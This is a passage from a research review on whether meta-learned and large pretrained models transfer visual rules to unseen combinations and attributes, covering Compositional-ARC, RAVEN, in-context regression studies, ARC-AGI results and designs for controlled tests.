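A model can also update its weights on the examples in a test puzzle before it answers, which is called test-time training. This resembles the inner step of MAML, but no outer loop has trained the starting weights for such updates.

Mondorf and colleagues tested how well a language model with 8 billion weights could infer and combine rules from examples. The team that won the ARC Prize in 2024 had already adapted the model to ARC-style puzzles. When it only read the examples, it solved 0.70% of the queries on the first split. In more than four fifths of its errors, it applied one or two of the transformations and ignored the rest. Mondorf and colleagues then trained it briefly on the examples from the test episodes, repeating them 48 times with the grids rotated or transposed, the colours swapped and the examples reordered. This training adjusted only a small set of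 added weights, and accuracy rose to 78.20%.

That is almost exactly the score of the small model (78.26%), which is about 1,400 times smaller and does not update its weights at test time. The small model was trained on tens of thousands of episodes of this puzzle, while the large one had general experience with grids and a short period of adaptation. It is unclear whether Mondorf and colleagues adapted the large model to each episode separately or to all the test episodes together. If they adapted it to all of them together, some of the gain would come from practice with this type of puzzle rather than from learning each episode's grammar.

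The two models also fail differently. After test-time training, 72% of the large model's errors were answers that applied only two of the three transformations, most often omitting the one signalled by the object's colour. The small model applied only two transformations in 9% of its errors and drew an object of the wrong shape in 71%. It seems to have learned that all three signals matter, but not always how to carry out the combined transformation.

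The general-purpose language models in the same comparison scored below 3%, but they all date from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

### What was new in the test episodes

The novelty in Compositional-ARC is narrower than "unseen transformation compositions", the phrase Mondorf and colleagues use, might suggest:

| Part of a test episode | Status in training |
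|---|---|
| Shape, colour and neighbour as signals | Familiar, used in every episode |
| Each of the five transformations | Familiar |
| Each pair of transformations | Familiar, because each belongs to three sets and only two sets were held out |
| The episode's grammar | New |
| The three transformations together | New |

This tests new combinations, like PGM's held-out pairs of triples. The 86.73% score is good evidence that meta-learning can produce that kind of transfer from pictures in a plain transformer, without relational attention or rule labels. It is not evidence about transfer to an unseen attribute, because colour had signalled transformations throughout training.

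Even for new combinations, the evidence is weaker than the thousands of test episodes suggest, because each split tests only two sets of transformations and the four splits cover six of the ten possible sets. *COGITAO*, a more recent generator of similar grid puzzles, has 28 transformations that can be combined. If all of them combined freely, there would be 3,276 sets of three, enough to hold out hundreds for testing.

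In Compositional-ARC, colour mostly determines which rule applies to an object, whereas in a matrix puzzle a rule governs colour itself. Only the colour-change transformation in Compositional-ARC acts on colour. A model could therefore be good at using colour to choose a rule and still be unable to continue a sequence of shades of grey.

The five transformations also never change, so the weights can store how to rotate or extend an object. The model only has to infer from the examples which signal goes with which transformation. Lake and Baroni's episodes require more inference, because the operations themselves vary between grammars.

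The training gives networks the kind of incentive that transfer between attributes should need. If shape signals rotation in one episode and colour does in the next, a network that ties rotation to shape will fail. Nobody has tested whether networks trained this way can handle a pairing that never occurred in training. The published data would allow this test, because Mondorf and colleagues record, for each episode, which transformation belongs to the shape, the colour and the neighbour. To create the counterpart of an unseen rule–attribute pair, a researcher could remove every episode in which colour signals rotation, train on the rest, and test on the removed ones.

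A strict test of an unseen attribute would need new episodes in which objects vary in colour throughout training but their colour is never informative. The network could then learn to ignore colour, as models trained on PGM without shape-colour rules can, and the examples in the test episode would have to be enough to make it use colour.

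## How the range of training tasks limits transfer

Meta-learning experiments usually draw their test episodes from the same generator as the training episodes and hold out only a few items. One objection to meta-learning is that a network may transfer what it learned only within the family of tasks it was trained on. Suppose the rule governs a different attribute in each training episode, and colour is one of them. A test episode with a rule on colour then comes from the same family, even if its pictures are new. Solving it shows transfer to an unseen attribute only if no training episode had a rule on colour, and in that case the network was never trained on what the test requires.

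### New to the episode or new to the family

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a paper on compositionality in minds and machines, distinguishes between a new query and a new episode. The study examples in an episode might show progression on size while the query asks for progression on the number of shapes. The query then differs in kind from the examples, but the episode as a whole can still be familiar, because the network has practised on thousands of episodes that required the same kind of step. Lake and Baroni conclude that their own method succeeds when a new episode comes from the same distribution as the training episodes, and that meta-learning alone will not enable a standard network to generalise beyond that distribution.

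A large training set can contain little variety. RAVEN's four rules and five attributes make 20 rule–attribute pairs, if every rule can govern every attribute. If a researcher generates a million episodes, each with new pictures and one rule on one attribute, they cover at most 16 pairs when colour is held out, and at most 19 when only the pairing of progression with colour is held out.

| Number of different examples in training | Colour held out | Only progression on colour held out |
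|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rule–attribute pairs | 16 | 19 |
| Attributes that follow a rule | 4 | 5 |
| Attributes that follow progression | 4 | 4 |

With colour held out, the network is trained on each of the 16 attribute-rule pairs about 62,500 times, but it has only four attributes to generalise from. Another million episodes would add more pictures but no new attributes. Letting all four attributes follow rules at once would raise the number of rule combinations to 4⁴ = 256, but there would still be only four attributes.

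With so few attributes, a network can learn a separate solution for each of the 16 pairs and use the support set only to identify which one applies. Its training loss would be as low as that of a network that had learned a general notion of progression. Hospedales and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a model can solve every training task without using the support set and then fails on new tasks.

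Other designs have many more attributes. In one experiment in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, each task used two feature dimensions out of 200, and the network trained on 12,000 such tasks. The test tasks used pairs of dimensions that had not occurred together in training, but each dimension had appeared in about 120 training tasks on average, so only the combinations were new. With this design, a researcher could hold out 20 dimensions entirely and still have 180 to train on, whereas RAVEN has only five attributes in total.

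### Instruction languages beyond the practised range

Willkomm and colleagues measured how far Lake and Baroni's method generalizes. They retrained the transformer that learns an artificial instruction language from 14 examples, then tested it and the three networks Lake and Baroni released. The study used only symbols, not images.

The retrained transformer answered 95.2% of new queries correctly on Lake and Baroni's 200 validation grammars, but most of those grammars contained little new structure. Each grammar has three function rules, and 178 of the 200 used three rule forms that had also appeared together in training, with different words and colours. Another 21 combined familiar forms in new ways, and only one contained a new form. Most queries were also easy, with about three quarters belonging to four categories on which the model scored above 90%. It scored 74.0% on rules that combine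 two strings of any length.

Accuracy fell as inputs got longer, even at lengths used in training. It was 98.4% for inputs of two symbols and 64.5% for inputs of eight, the longest in training. It dropped to 16.3% for nine symbols and was below 1% for ten or more. At the lengths used in training, the model still reproduced at least 99% of the study examples, so it could read them accurately. In training, 69.3% of queries had only two to four symbols.

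Extra study examples could also hurt performance. A transformer trained with 15 examples per episode scored 88% when given 25 and 41% when given 40. A learner that inferred the rules from the examples should benefit from having more of them. The network seems to have adapted to the number of examples per episode, along with other properties of its training tasks.

The result closest to the question of unseen attributes comes from Willkomm and colleagues, who varied the forms of the rules. They first tested a transformer on rules that paired familiar left-hand and right-hand sides in combinations that never occurred in training. It scored 95%, compared with 96% on familiar rules of the same length. They then changed a property that had been the same in every training grammar, such as the position of the function word or the number of its arguments. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 45%, although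 the study examples demonstrated the new rules just as often.

The model showed the same limit with basic words, each of which stood for one colour in training. When the study examples implied that "dax" meant "blue yellow", the model reproduced all the examples but gave a single colour for "dax" on its own. If this pattern carries over to pictures, meta-training should help with unseen rule–attribute pairs, which recombine familiar parts, but help much less with attributes that never followed a rule in training.

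Willkomm and colleagues also tested chains built from two rules. One rule, f, reverses what is on either side of it, like "kiki" in Lake and Baroni's language, and the other, g, keeps the order. The examples showed f and g combined in both orders, and the transformer reproduced all of them. But in grammars that list f first, it failed on every query that applied f, g and f in turn. When the researchers asked for the inner part and the outer step as separate questions, it got both right 98.8% of the time. About 80% of its answers to the full chain would have been correct if all three rules had been f.

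Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that Lake and Baroni expected success only within the training distribution, which accounts for the failures on longer inputs and new rule forms. They argue that the failures on chains are different because the rules and lengths both lie within the practised range. This is reasonable but depends on how finely one describes the range. Only about a quarter of the training queries applied more than one function rule, so chains of three alternating rules must have been rare. Lake and Baroni could reply that more practice with chains would fix the problem. Willkomm and colleagues answer that this would add one more practised structure without enabling the network to derive it from its parts.

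The study has two limitations as a test of the general objection. The researchers trained each configuration only once, although the released networks showed similar limits. They also had no human scores on the hardest conditions, so it is unclear whether people would manage the chains.

### When an unseen combination is not new

Training can also cover more than a list of held-out items suggests, which makes transfer look better than it is. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, using small transformers that apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. The functions include sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, and returning the most frequent letter.

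Different sequences of functions can give the same output for every input. For "banana", sorting, then taking the most frequent letter, then keeping the vowels gives "a". Taking the most frequent letter first and sorting last also gives "a". A network trained on one sequence can therefore answer the other without combining anything. Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences whose outputs matched on at least 1% of random inputs and put each group entirely in training or entirely in testing. The accuracy of networks trained only on final answers then dropped to nearly zero. Networks that also learned the intermediate steps did not depend on these overlaps in the same way, but both kinds did worse when functions appeared in positions they had rarely occupied in training.

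Pruthi and colleagues argue that "unseen" should mean the whole mapping from input to output is new. Capone (2026) applied a similar standard to coloured grids in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*. The training grids were augmented, as is common, with rotated, reflected and recoloured versions. Of 212 held-out pairs of operations, only six computed a transformation absent from training. For instance, flipping a grid horizontally and then vertically is the same as turning it by 180 degrees, and recolouring an object before moving it gives the same result as recolouring it afterwards. Of 300 held-out triples, 100 were new.

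Capone therefore measured transfer only on those 100 triples. One network reads the worked examples and sends a message to another, which applies the rule to a new grid. With an unrestricted message, the pair got 63.8% of single operations exactly right, but only 19.2% of the new triples. Copying the input would score zero, so the networks did compose some operations, though much less reliably than they applied single ones.

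The same check would be useful for Compositional-ARC's held-out sets of transformations. A reflection doesn't change an object that is symmetrical about the mirror line, so for such an object "reflect, move, extend" gives the same picture as the familiar pair "move, extend".

### How many different tasks a network needs

Researchers have mostly used linear regression to study the effect of the number of training tasks, because it lets them count tasks exactly and measure how far a test task is from the training tasks. Each task is a hidden list of weights w. The network reads example pairs of x and y = w · x, then predicts y for a new x. Its own weights stay frozen, as in Lake and Baroni's method.

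*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) reports a threshold in the number of training tasks a transformer needs before it can solve new ones. With up to about 64 distinct training tasks, the transformer made predictions as if only those tasks existed, and it could not solve new ones. With many more it began to solve new tasks, and in one set of small networks, training on more than about 2,900 tasks worked as well as training on an unlimited number. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift from memorising to generalising in several other settings, including predicting draws from urns. According to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), the shift also occurs when the training tasks have internal structure, and the point at which it occurs does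 not depend on which tasks the researcher tests.

These thresholds are specific to regression, so we can't use them to determine how many attributes a matrix-puzzle solver needs. They do show that the number of different tasks matters separately from the number of episodes, and four attributes is very few compared with the thresholds.

In most of this work, the new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead trained transformers on only part of the space of tasks. Each task was a weight vector of length 1 in ten dimensions, so the tasks formed the surface of a sphere. They trained the transformers on a cap around one pole and tested them on the rest of the sphere. The caps ranged from 15 degrees, measured from the pole, to 180 degrees, which covers the whole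 sphere.

Transformers trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees did well only inside the cap, although those trained on 45 degrees or more showed some transfer outside it. Transformers trained on caps of about 120 degrees or more did equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. This is evidence against the strict form of the objection, because an estimator that assumed every task came from the training cap could not have done well outside it.

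However, the transformers generalised to the remaining tasks only after training on nearly the whole space. In ten dimensions most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, and a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94% of it, by direct calculation. When Goddard and colleagues added noise to the examples, the transition moved to about 135 degrees, which covers more than 99%. Across 480 further networks, they found that the number of tasks and their spread both affected generalisation. Networks trained on too few tasks memorised them, and networks trained on many similar tasks generalised only to other tasks of that kind.

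Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, proved a related limit for a simplified transformer with a single layer. Their training tasks come from a few separate groups, each confined to certain directions in the space of weights. The trained model can solve any task that is a weighted sum of those directions, even one that never occurs in training. If it trains on vectors along the north–south line and vectors along the east–west line, for example, it can handle north-east too. It cannot handle tasks that point out of this plane. The error on a test task is then

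q sin²(θ) + σ²

where q is the number of directions that training covered, θ is the angle between the test tasks and those directions, and σ² is the noise that no model can remove. With q = 4, the avoidable error is 1 at 30 degrees and 4 at 90 degrees, where the model does no better than always answering zero. The formula holds for an unlimited number of examples, so a longer support set does not help. Experiments with a larger, standard transformer showed the same pattern.

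A network can fail on a new task even when the task's direction lies within the span of the training directions. On Goddard and colleagues' sphere, networks trained on narrow caps failed outside them, although the vectors in even a narrow cap span all ten dimensions.

The theorem suggests that the transfer of visual rules depends heavily on how the network encodes attributes. Learn-VRF applies one set of formulas to every attribute, so a rule on colour stays within the directions practised in training. An image network might instead encode colour in numbers that no training rule used, and a rule on colour would then fall outside those directions. This is only an analogy, because Kwon and colleagues proved their result for linear regression.

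### Symbolic matrix puzzles and generated pictures

S-RAVEN, a symbolic version of Raven's matrices that Simon Schug and colleagues introduced, is closer to the problem. Each panel is a short list of integers instead of a picture. *In-Context Compositional Learning via Sparse Coding Transformer* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a version with four features, each following one of eight rules, and held out 25% of the rule combinations for testing.

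With four layers and 40 million training tasks, a standard transformer solved 58.1% of the test puzzles. HYLA, a modified transformer by Schug and colleagues, solved 73.2%, and Chen and colleagues' design solved 76.3%. As the number of training tasks rose from 10 to 40 million, the four-layer version of their model improved from 63.1% to 76.3%, and an eight-layer version improved from 72.6% to 82.7%.

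Those millions of tasks fall into far fewer kinds. Eight rules on four features give 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, or fewer if the order of the features doesn't matter, and only three quarters of these occur in training. Tasks with the same combination differ only in their numbers. Each rule almost certainly appears with each feature in training, so the test measures transfer to new combinations of familiar rule–attribute pairs, as PGM's held-out pairs of triples do.

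*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested the two kinds of variety separately in image-generating models. With the training set fixed at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images, the models drew new combinations of colour and shape more accurately when the images covered more combinations than when they contained more examples of each. In the terms of the table above, adding pairs helps more than adding episodes. The models had seen each colour and shape in training, so the result does not extend to a new attribute.

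### Which tasks to practise

More varied training tasks do not always help. *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning* (2023) found that reducing the diversity of training tasks sometimes improved MAML on standard image-classification problems. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) compared ordinary task sampling with sampling that favoured variety, and found that accuracy depended more on how similar the training tasks were to the test tasks than on their diversity. Adding training rules about size or position might therefore do little for a matrix-puzzle solver that has to handle colour. Rules about properties that resemble colour, such as the darkness of an outline or the density of a texture, might help more, but only if colour still counts as new in the test.

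Even when the training tasks have the right structure, a network may also fail to learn it. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020) trained agents on tasks built from compositional rules. Human behaviour on the tasks was consistent with having learned the structure, but the agents used other strategies despite training on it. The paper concludes that architecture still matters and that putting the structure into the training tasks may not be enough.

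A small experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the point about architecture. They trained one-layer networks on image puzzles whose panels had small shapes in the top-left and bottom-right corners, then tested them with shapes in the other two corners. A standard transformer produced only a blur, even on the training arrangement. Chen and colleagues' network, which applies the pattern it finds in the first two rows to the third, drew the correct panel for both arrangements. It could handle the new arrangement because its design included this step, which it could not have learned from the training tasks.

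Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) compared different sets of training tasks in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*. They built thousands of tasks from photographs with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many separate features. These features often match concepts such as fabric items or small animals. In each episode, a transformer saw a sequence of images with feedback and had to work out which concept the feedback depended on. The researchers then measured how well the transformer's image representations predicted human judgements, such as which of three pictures is the odd one out.

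Meta-training improved these predictions in almost all comparisons. The gains were smaller when the tasks came from the network's raw, mixed activity instead of separate features, or from an earlier layer that responds to textures and parts of objects. A control network trained on the same tasks without episodes, with a fixed output for each concept, did worse than the meta-trained one in most comparisons, so exposure to varied material does not explain the whole gain.

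Meta-trained models again predicted brain activity better than the control, but the choice of tasks made no consistent difference. Demircan and colleagues measured how closely models resembled humans throughout, not how accurately they handled new concepts or puzzles. Their results suggest that tasks based on clearly separated, abstract properties would be a good choice for meta-training on visual rules, but do not show that such tasks would produce transfer.

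### New types of puzzle

A new type of puzzle differs more from a model's training tasks than a new attribute does. *Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning* introduced UCGS-T, a single model for several types of puzzle. It learns to predict one picture from the others in the problem. In a matrix, it chooses the candidate that is most probable given the eight panels, and in an odd-one-out puzzle, it chooses the picture that is hardest to predict from the rest. Like the models built to treat every attribute alike, it uses the same weights for every visual concept it finds.

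The researchers trained UCGS-T in the ordinary way, only on matrix puzzles from RAVEN and PGM's neutral regime, then tested it on three other types of puzzle without further training. In one version, the new puzzles used rules and attributes from RAVEN, while in the other, the rules or attributes were new too. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with chance level in brackets.

| Type of puzzle | Familiar rules and attributes | New rules or attributes |
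|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | 33.6 (11.1) | 30.4 (22.5) |
| Visual analogy | 35.8 (12.5) | 28.8 (25.0) |
| Assigning a picture to one of two groups | 84.6 (50.0) | 52.8 (50.0) |

Familiar rules transferred partly to new formats, with scores about three times chance on the first two types. When the rules or attributes were also new, UCGS-T scored only 7.9, 3.8 and 2.8 points above guessing. The researchers see scores of around 30% on odd-one-out and analogy puzzles as a sign of some generalisation in abstract reasoning.

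The other models in the same experiment make that doubtful. One scored 6.0% on RAVEN and 14.1% on PGM, so it had learned almost nothing about matrix puzzles. It still scored 32.9% on the new odd-one-out puzzles and 30.7% on the new analogies, slightly better than UCGS-T on both. A model can evidently reach 30% on these puzzles without learning any rules to transfer, perhaps because the correct picture tends to look different from the others in simple ways.

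## Large pretrained models on visual rule puzzles

General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini have trained on far more varied material than the networks discussed so far, most of which learned from one or two kinds of puzzle. They can also infer a rule from examples in their input. If a narrow range of training tasks is what limits transfer, these models should more easily apply a familiar rule to an unfamiliar attribute.

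Nobody outside the developers knows which attributes are unfamiliar to a large pretrained model. RAVEN has been public since 2019, and many papers describe its rules in words. A model's training data may include descriptions of colour progression, or the puzzles themselves. Its score shows how well it solves matrix puzzles, but even a high score can't show that it transferred a rule to an unseen attribute.

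### Pictures and text

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models on matrix puzzles in picture and text form. The picture test uses 140 puzzles from the original RAVEN, 20 for each layout, and shows each matrix and its eight candidate answers in a single image. The text test has 200 puzzles with a string of characters in each cell. One rule applies along the rows and another down the columns. For example, the strings might grow by two characters per cell along a row, while those in a column all begin with a digit. The models either chose the missing string from eight candidates or wrote it themselves, in which case a program checked it against the rules.

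On the pictures, Qwen3-VL-235B averaged 49.3% over the seven layouts, Gemini 3 Pro 40.0%, GLM 4.6V 35.7% and GPT-5 27.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini scored between 20% and 23%. The other three scored at or near chance (12.5%). The scores for individual layouts are rough because each puzzle is worth five percentage points. GPT-5 solved eight of the 20 puzzles with one object above the other but only one of the 20 with objects side by side, although the two layouts differ only in direction.

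For three of the models, Haznitrama and colleagues give the text scores in both answer formats (all figures in per cent):

| Solver | Pictures, eight candidates | Text, eight candidates | Text, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.9 | 54.0 | 60.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.1 | 56.0 | 38.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 10.0 | 69.0 | 55.5 |
| People | 81.4 | 43.0 | 44.4 |

People did much worse on the strings than on the pictures, while the models did better on the strings. The human text scores come from only nine people, who solved 15 puzzles in each format. The two tests also use different rules, so the comparison doesn't measure visual ability alone. Text rules such as counting vowels or checking alphabetical order may be easier for a language model than for a person.

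The pictures still have the original RAVEN's biased answer sets, but the general-purpose models evidently didn't find that shortcut.

Models also did poorly on matrix puzzles in two other studies. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares models with children on six tasks. The models did relatively well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics but poorly on matrix reasoning, where even the commercial frontier models did not reach high scores. In *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026), a model answered 70 RAVEN puzzles by marking its choice on the image, and 16 of its marks (22.9%) overlapped the correct candidate enough to pass. This figure may be generous because the measure does not check whether the model also marked other candidates. On a logic puzzle in the same work, a similarly lenient measure passed 99.0% of the answers when only 49.0% were exactly right.

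The best score on puzzles shown as pictures belongs to a video generator, Sora 2, which solved 11 of 15 matrices in Deng (2025), *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation*. The study gave models an unsolved matrix as the first frame and judged whether the video ended with the right panel in place. The puzzles were simple generated ones, though, and Sora 2 had trouble with rotations and combinations of rules.

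### Misreading the panel or missing the rule

A model can fail a picture puzzle by misreading a panel or by reading every panel correctly and still missing the rule. Haznitrama and colleagues found both errors in the models' written reasoning. Some models described features that were not in the picture, while others overlooked a simple rule and proposed a more elaborate one. On one puzzle with three-by-three grids, GPT-5 inferred that the panels in a row were superimposed, when a simple local pattern was enough. Gemini 3 Pro made a similar error on a text puzzle, where it tried to fit strings of 6, 10 and 13 characters into an arithmetic series, although the rule concerned the type of character. Haznitrama and colleagues give examples of these errors on the matrices but do not count them, so the share of each is unknown.

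They also gave the models hints about which patterns to look for. On average, the hints did not significantly change the results on either test, so missing information about the possible rules was probably not the models' main problem.

Giving a model tools for inspecting the image does not necessarily help. In one matrix puzzle in *VRIQ* (2026), a model spent 352 seconds cropping cells and running a circle detector. It identified that the grid of circles grew from panel to panel, but it still miscounted the circles in the candidate answers and missed the rule, which removes from the third column any circle that is black in both of the first two columns.

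Newer models have had serious trouble with visual perception alone. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 questions that require careful looking, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. GPT-5.5 answered 10.6% correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. These questions are not matrix puzzles, but a model that can't count regions will also struggle to count shapes in a crowded panel.

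Small reading errors add up quickly. A single-object matrix has eight panels with three attributes each, or 24 values to read. A model that reads each value correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 24 right in only 29% of puzzles. Its accuracy on the puzzles could be higher, since some misreadings are harmless. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) reports that, for seven models on other kinds of puzzle board, success depended more closely on whether a model had read the whole board correctly than on its average accuracy per symbol. Replacing the drawn symbols with text made the models much better at telling them apart.

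Models may also write out less reasoning when a question is presented as an image. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters in response to school mathematics problems given as text, but 32 when the same problems were given as images. Training models to write out their reasoning for images closed much of the gap between the two formats. A low score on an image-based test can therefore understate how well a model would do if it worked through the puzzle.

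Accuracy can also overstate a model's reasoning ability. Sule, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?*, fine-tuned two small vision-language models on visual puzzles and raised accuracy on 400 test puzzles from 24.7% to 48.8%. They found that some correct answers came from flawed reasoning. Half of the test puzzles came from the two collections used in training, so part of the gain may come from learning familiar kinds of puzzle.

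### Numbers in place of panels

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that converted Raven's matrices into "digit matrices", in which each drawn element becomes a numerical list of its attributes. That work found that language models did about as well as people. With this format, the models don't have to interpret an image, or work out what the attributes are, because the researchers have already chosen them.

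Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues, in *Towards Learning to Reason*, used this approach to compare GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B with ARLC, a successor to Learn-VRF that also learns one set of formulas for all attributes. ARLC's template adds up to six values and subtracts up to six, twice as many as Learn-VRF's, and it has only 480 adjustable weights. The test used 500 single-object puzzles from I-RAVEN. In one prompt, the model had to complete the third of these rows:

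- 8, 2, 6
- 1, 0, 1
- 8, 7, ?

The rule is subtraction and the answer is 1. GPT-4 answered 6.

GPT-4's score depended heavily on how it was prompted. It scored 46.8% when it received all the attributes at once and chose among the eight candidate panels, and 74.8% when it predicted the missing panel without seeing the candidates. Also using a separate query for each attribute raised the score to 91.4%, and taking a majority vote over seven answers raised it to 93.2%.

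Hersche and colleagues then built I-RAVEN-X, which keeps I-RAVEN's four rules and three attributes but allows longer rows and larger values. They used rows of ten panels and values up to 50, 100 or 1,000. In an arithmetic row, the last value is either the sum of the nine before it or the first value minus the next eight. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ARLC's scores averaged over five training runs.

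| Solver | I-RAVEN | Range 50 | Range 100 | Range 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, whole puzzles | 93.2 | 82.2 | 79.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3 70B, whole puzzles | 85.0 | 76.8 | 73.0 | 74.2 |
| ARLC, whole puzzles | 98.6 | 86.3 | 88.0 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4, arithmetic only | 73.6 | 30.4 | 25.1 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3 70B, arithmetic only | 45.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| ARLC, arithmetic only | 99.2 | 95.5 | 96.3 | 95.3 |

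GPT-4 scores 76.6% at the widest range of I-RAVEN-X, about what a solver with no grasp of arithmetic would get. Size and colour each follow the arithmetic rule in a quarter of the puzzles, and shape never does. Suppose the solver handles every other rule and, when an attribute follows the arithmetic rule, guesses between the two values that the candidates offer. It then gets size and colour each right 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 7/8 of the time, and both right (7/8)² ≈ 76.6% of the time.

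ARLC was trained only on the range up to 50. For larger numbers, the researchers used a longer dictionary of number vectors and kept the same formulas. As with Learn-VRF, most of this transfer to unseen values follows from the design. The learned formulas were not perfect elsewhere, so ARLC's lead on whole puzzles at the widest range is only six points. A version with handwritten formulas scored 99.7%.

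I-RAVEN-X widens the range of attribute values, but its prompts contain only the three attributes that matter, so it does not test whether a model can ignore irrelevant ones. According to Hersche and colleagues, language models' accuracy fell considerably in a follow-up study that added confounding attributes and made the values uncertain. Those conditions are closer to a picture puzzle, where the solver has to work out what to ignore.

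GPT-4 and Llama-3 date from 2023 and 2024, so the finding that they have trouble with sums is outdated. The prompt format has a more lasting limitation. The prompts for single attributes contain rows of numbers and never name the attribute, so a progression from 2 to 4 to 6 is the same text whether the numbers stand for sizes or shades of grey. The test can therefore show whether a model finds the rule, but not whether it would transfer that rule from size to colour.

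### New rules in ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI puzzles, which began with Chollet's 2019 corpus, come closest to testing whether large models can find rules that are new to them. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver infers from three to five pairs of coloured grids and applies to a new grid. The answer must be correct in every cell, and the official scores come from hidden puzzles.

Progress has been fast. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, February 2026) reports a best score above 96% on the original puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, which requires longer chains of steps, the best score was 84.6%, compared with 60% for the average person who took the test. Those scores came from large commercial models. In the 2025 competition, which limits computing power, the winner reached only 24%, even with hundreds of thousands of synthetic training examples.

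*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 four teams had passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, had reached 91.25%. The winning system ran offline, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, in which agents built on an open-source language model write and test small programs that transform the grids. A further step then inspects the solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It uses the examples much as a meta-learner uses a support set, but it can explicitly check a guess before committing to it.

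ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid pairs with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The best system scored 12.58% on a preview in July 2025. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra under the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. The model wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with the same kind of support, according to Faisal.

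Low scores may reflect the test set-up as well as the model's ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did badly at simple two-dimensional games. Retaining its reasoning and compressing long histories tripled the score.

GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0, which scored below 3% on Compositional-ARC, the coloured-grid test of combined transformations, predate almost all of this progress.

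ARC-AGI tests new rules on familiar attributes. Its designers restrict it to basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and its static grids use ten colours that also appear in the public training puzzles. They keep the grids small to make them easy to perceive. These choices probably help explain how some models did well on ARC-AGI-2 while others released around the same time failed most RAVEN pictures.

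### What a controlled test would need

To test transfer in a large model, researchers need an attribute that no rule governed in its training. One way to get one is to invent it after the training data ends. But anything a person can draw also has a shape, a shade and a position, and the attribute counts as new only if no familiar one reveals the answer. For example, if the new attribute is how far a dot has moved along a winding line, a model might solve the puzzle from the dot's position alone.

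Researchers would also have to test separately whether the model can perceive the new attribute, by asking it to put the attribute's values in order. Suppose it orders them correctly 95% of the time, solves 90% of puzzles with a progression on size, and solves 50% with a progression on the new attribute. If the answer sets are like I-RAVEN's and the new attribute always separates the candidates, the model would score 50% by ignoring that attribute. Its failure would then be in transferring the rule. The puzzles would have to be pictures, and the researchers would need several invented attributes, since a result from one might depend on that choice. They would also have to keep the puzzles private, as ARC Prize does with its hidden set, or later models could be trained on them.

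Instead of inventing an attribute, researchers could use a model whose training data is public as well as its weights, and search that data for an attribute that rules seldom or never govern. A text search would miss pictures and paraphrases such as "each square is darker than the last", so an empty result would be weaker evidence that the model had not seen such rules than an invented attribute would be.

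Open models also let researchers check whether progression on size and progression on colour produce similar internal activity. Shah and colleagues note that closed commercial models may not give stable access to their internal representations. Researchers could train a small vision-language model twice, once on all its data and once with every colour rule removed, and compare the two versions on colour puzzles. This would repeat PGM's held-out regime with a much wider range of training data.
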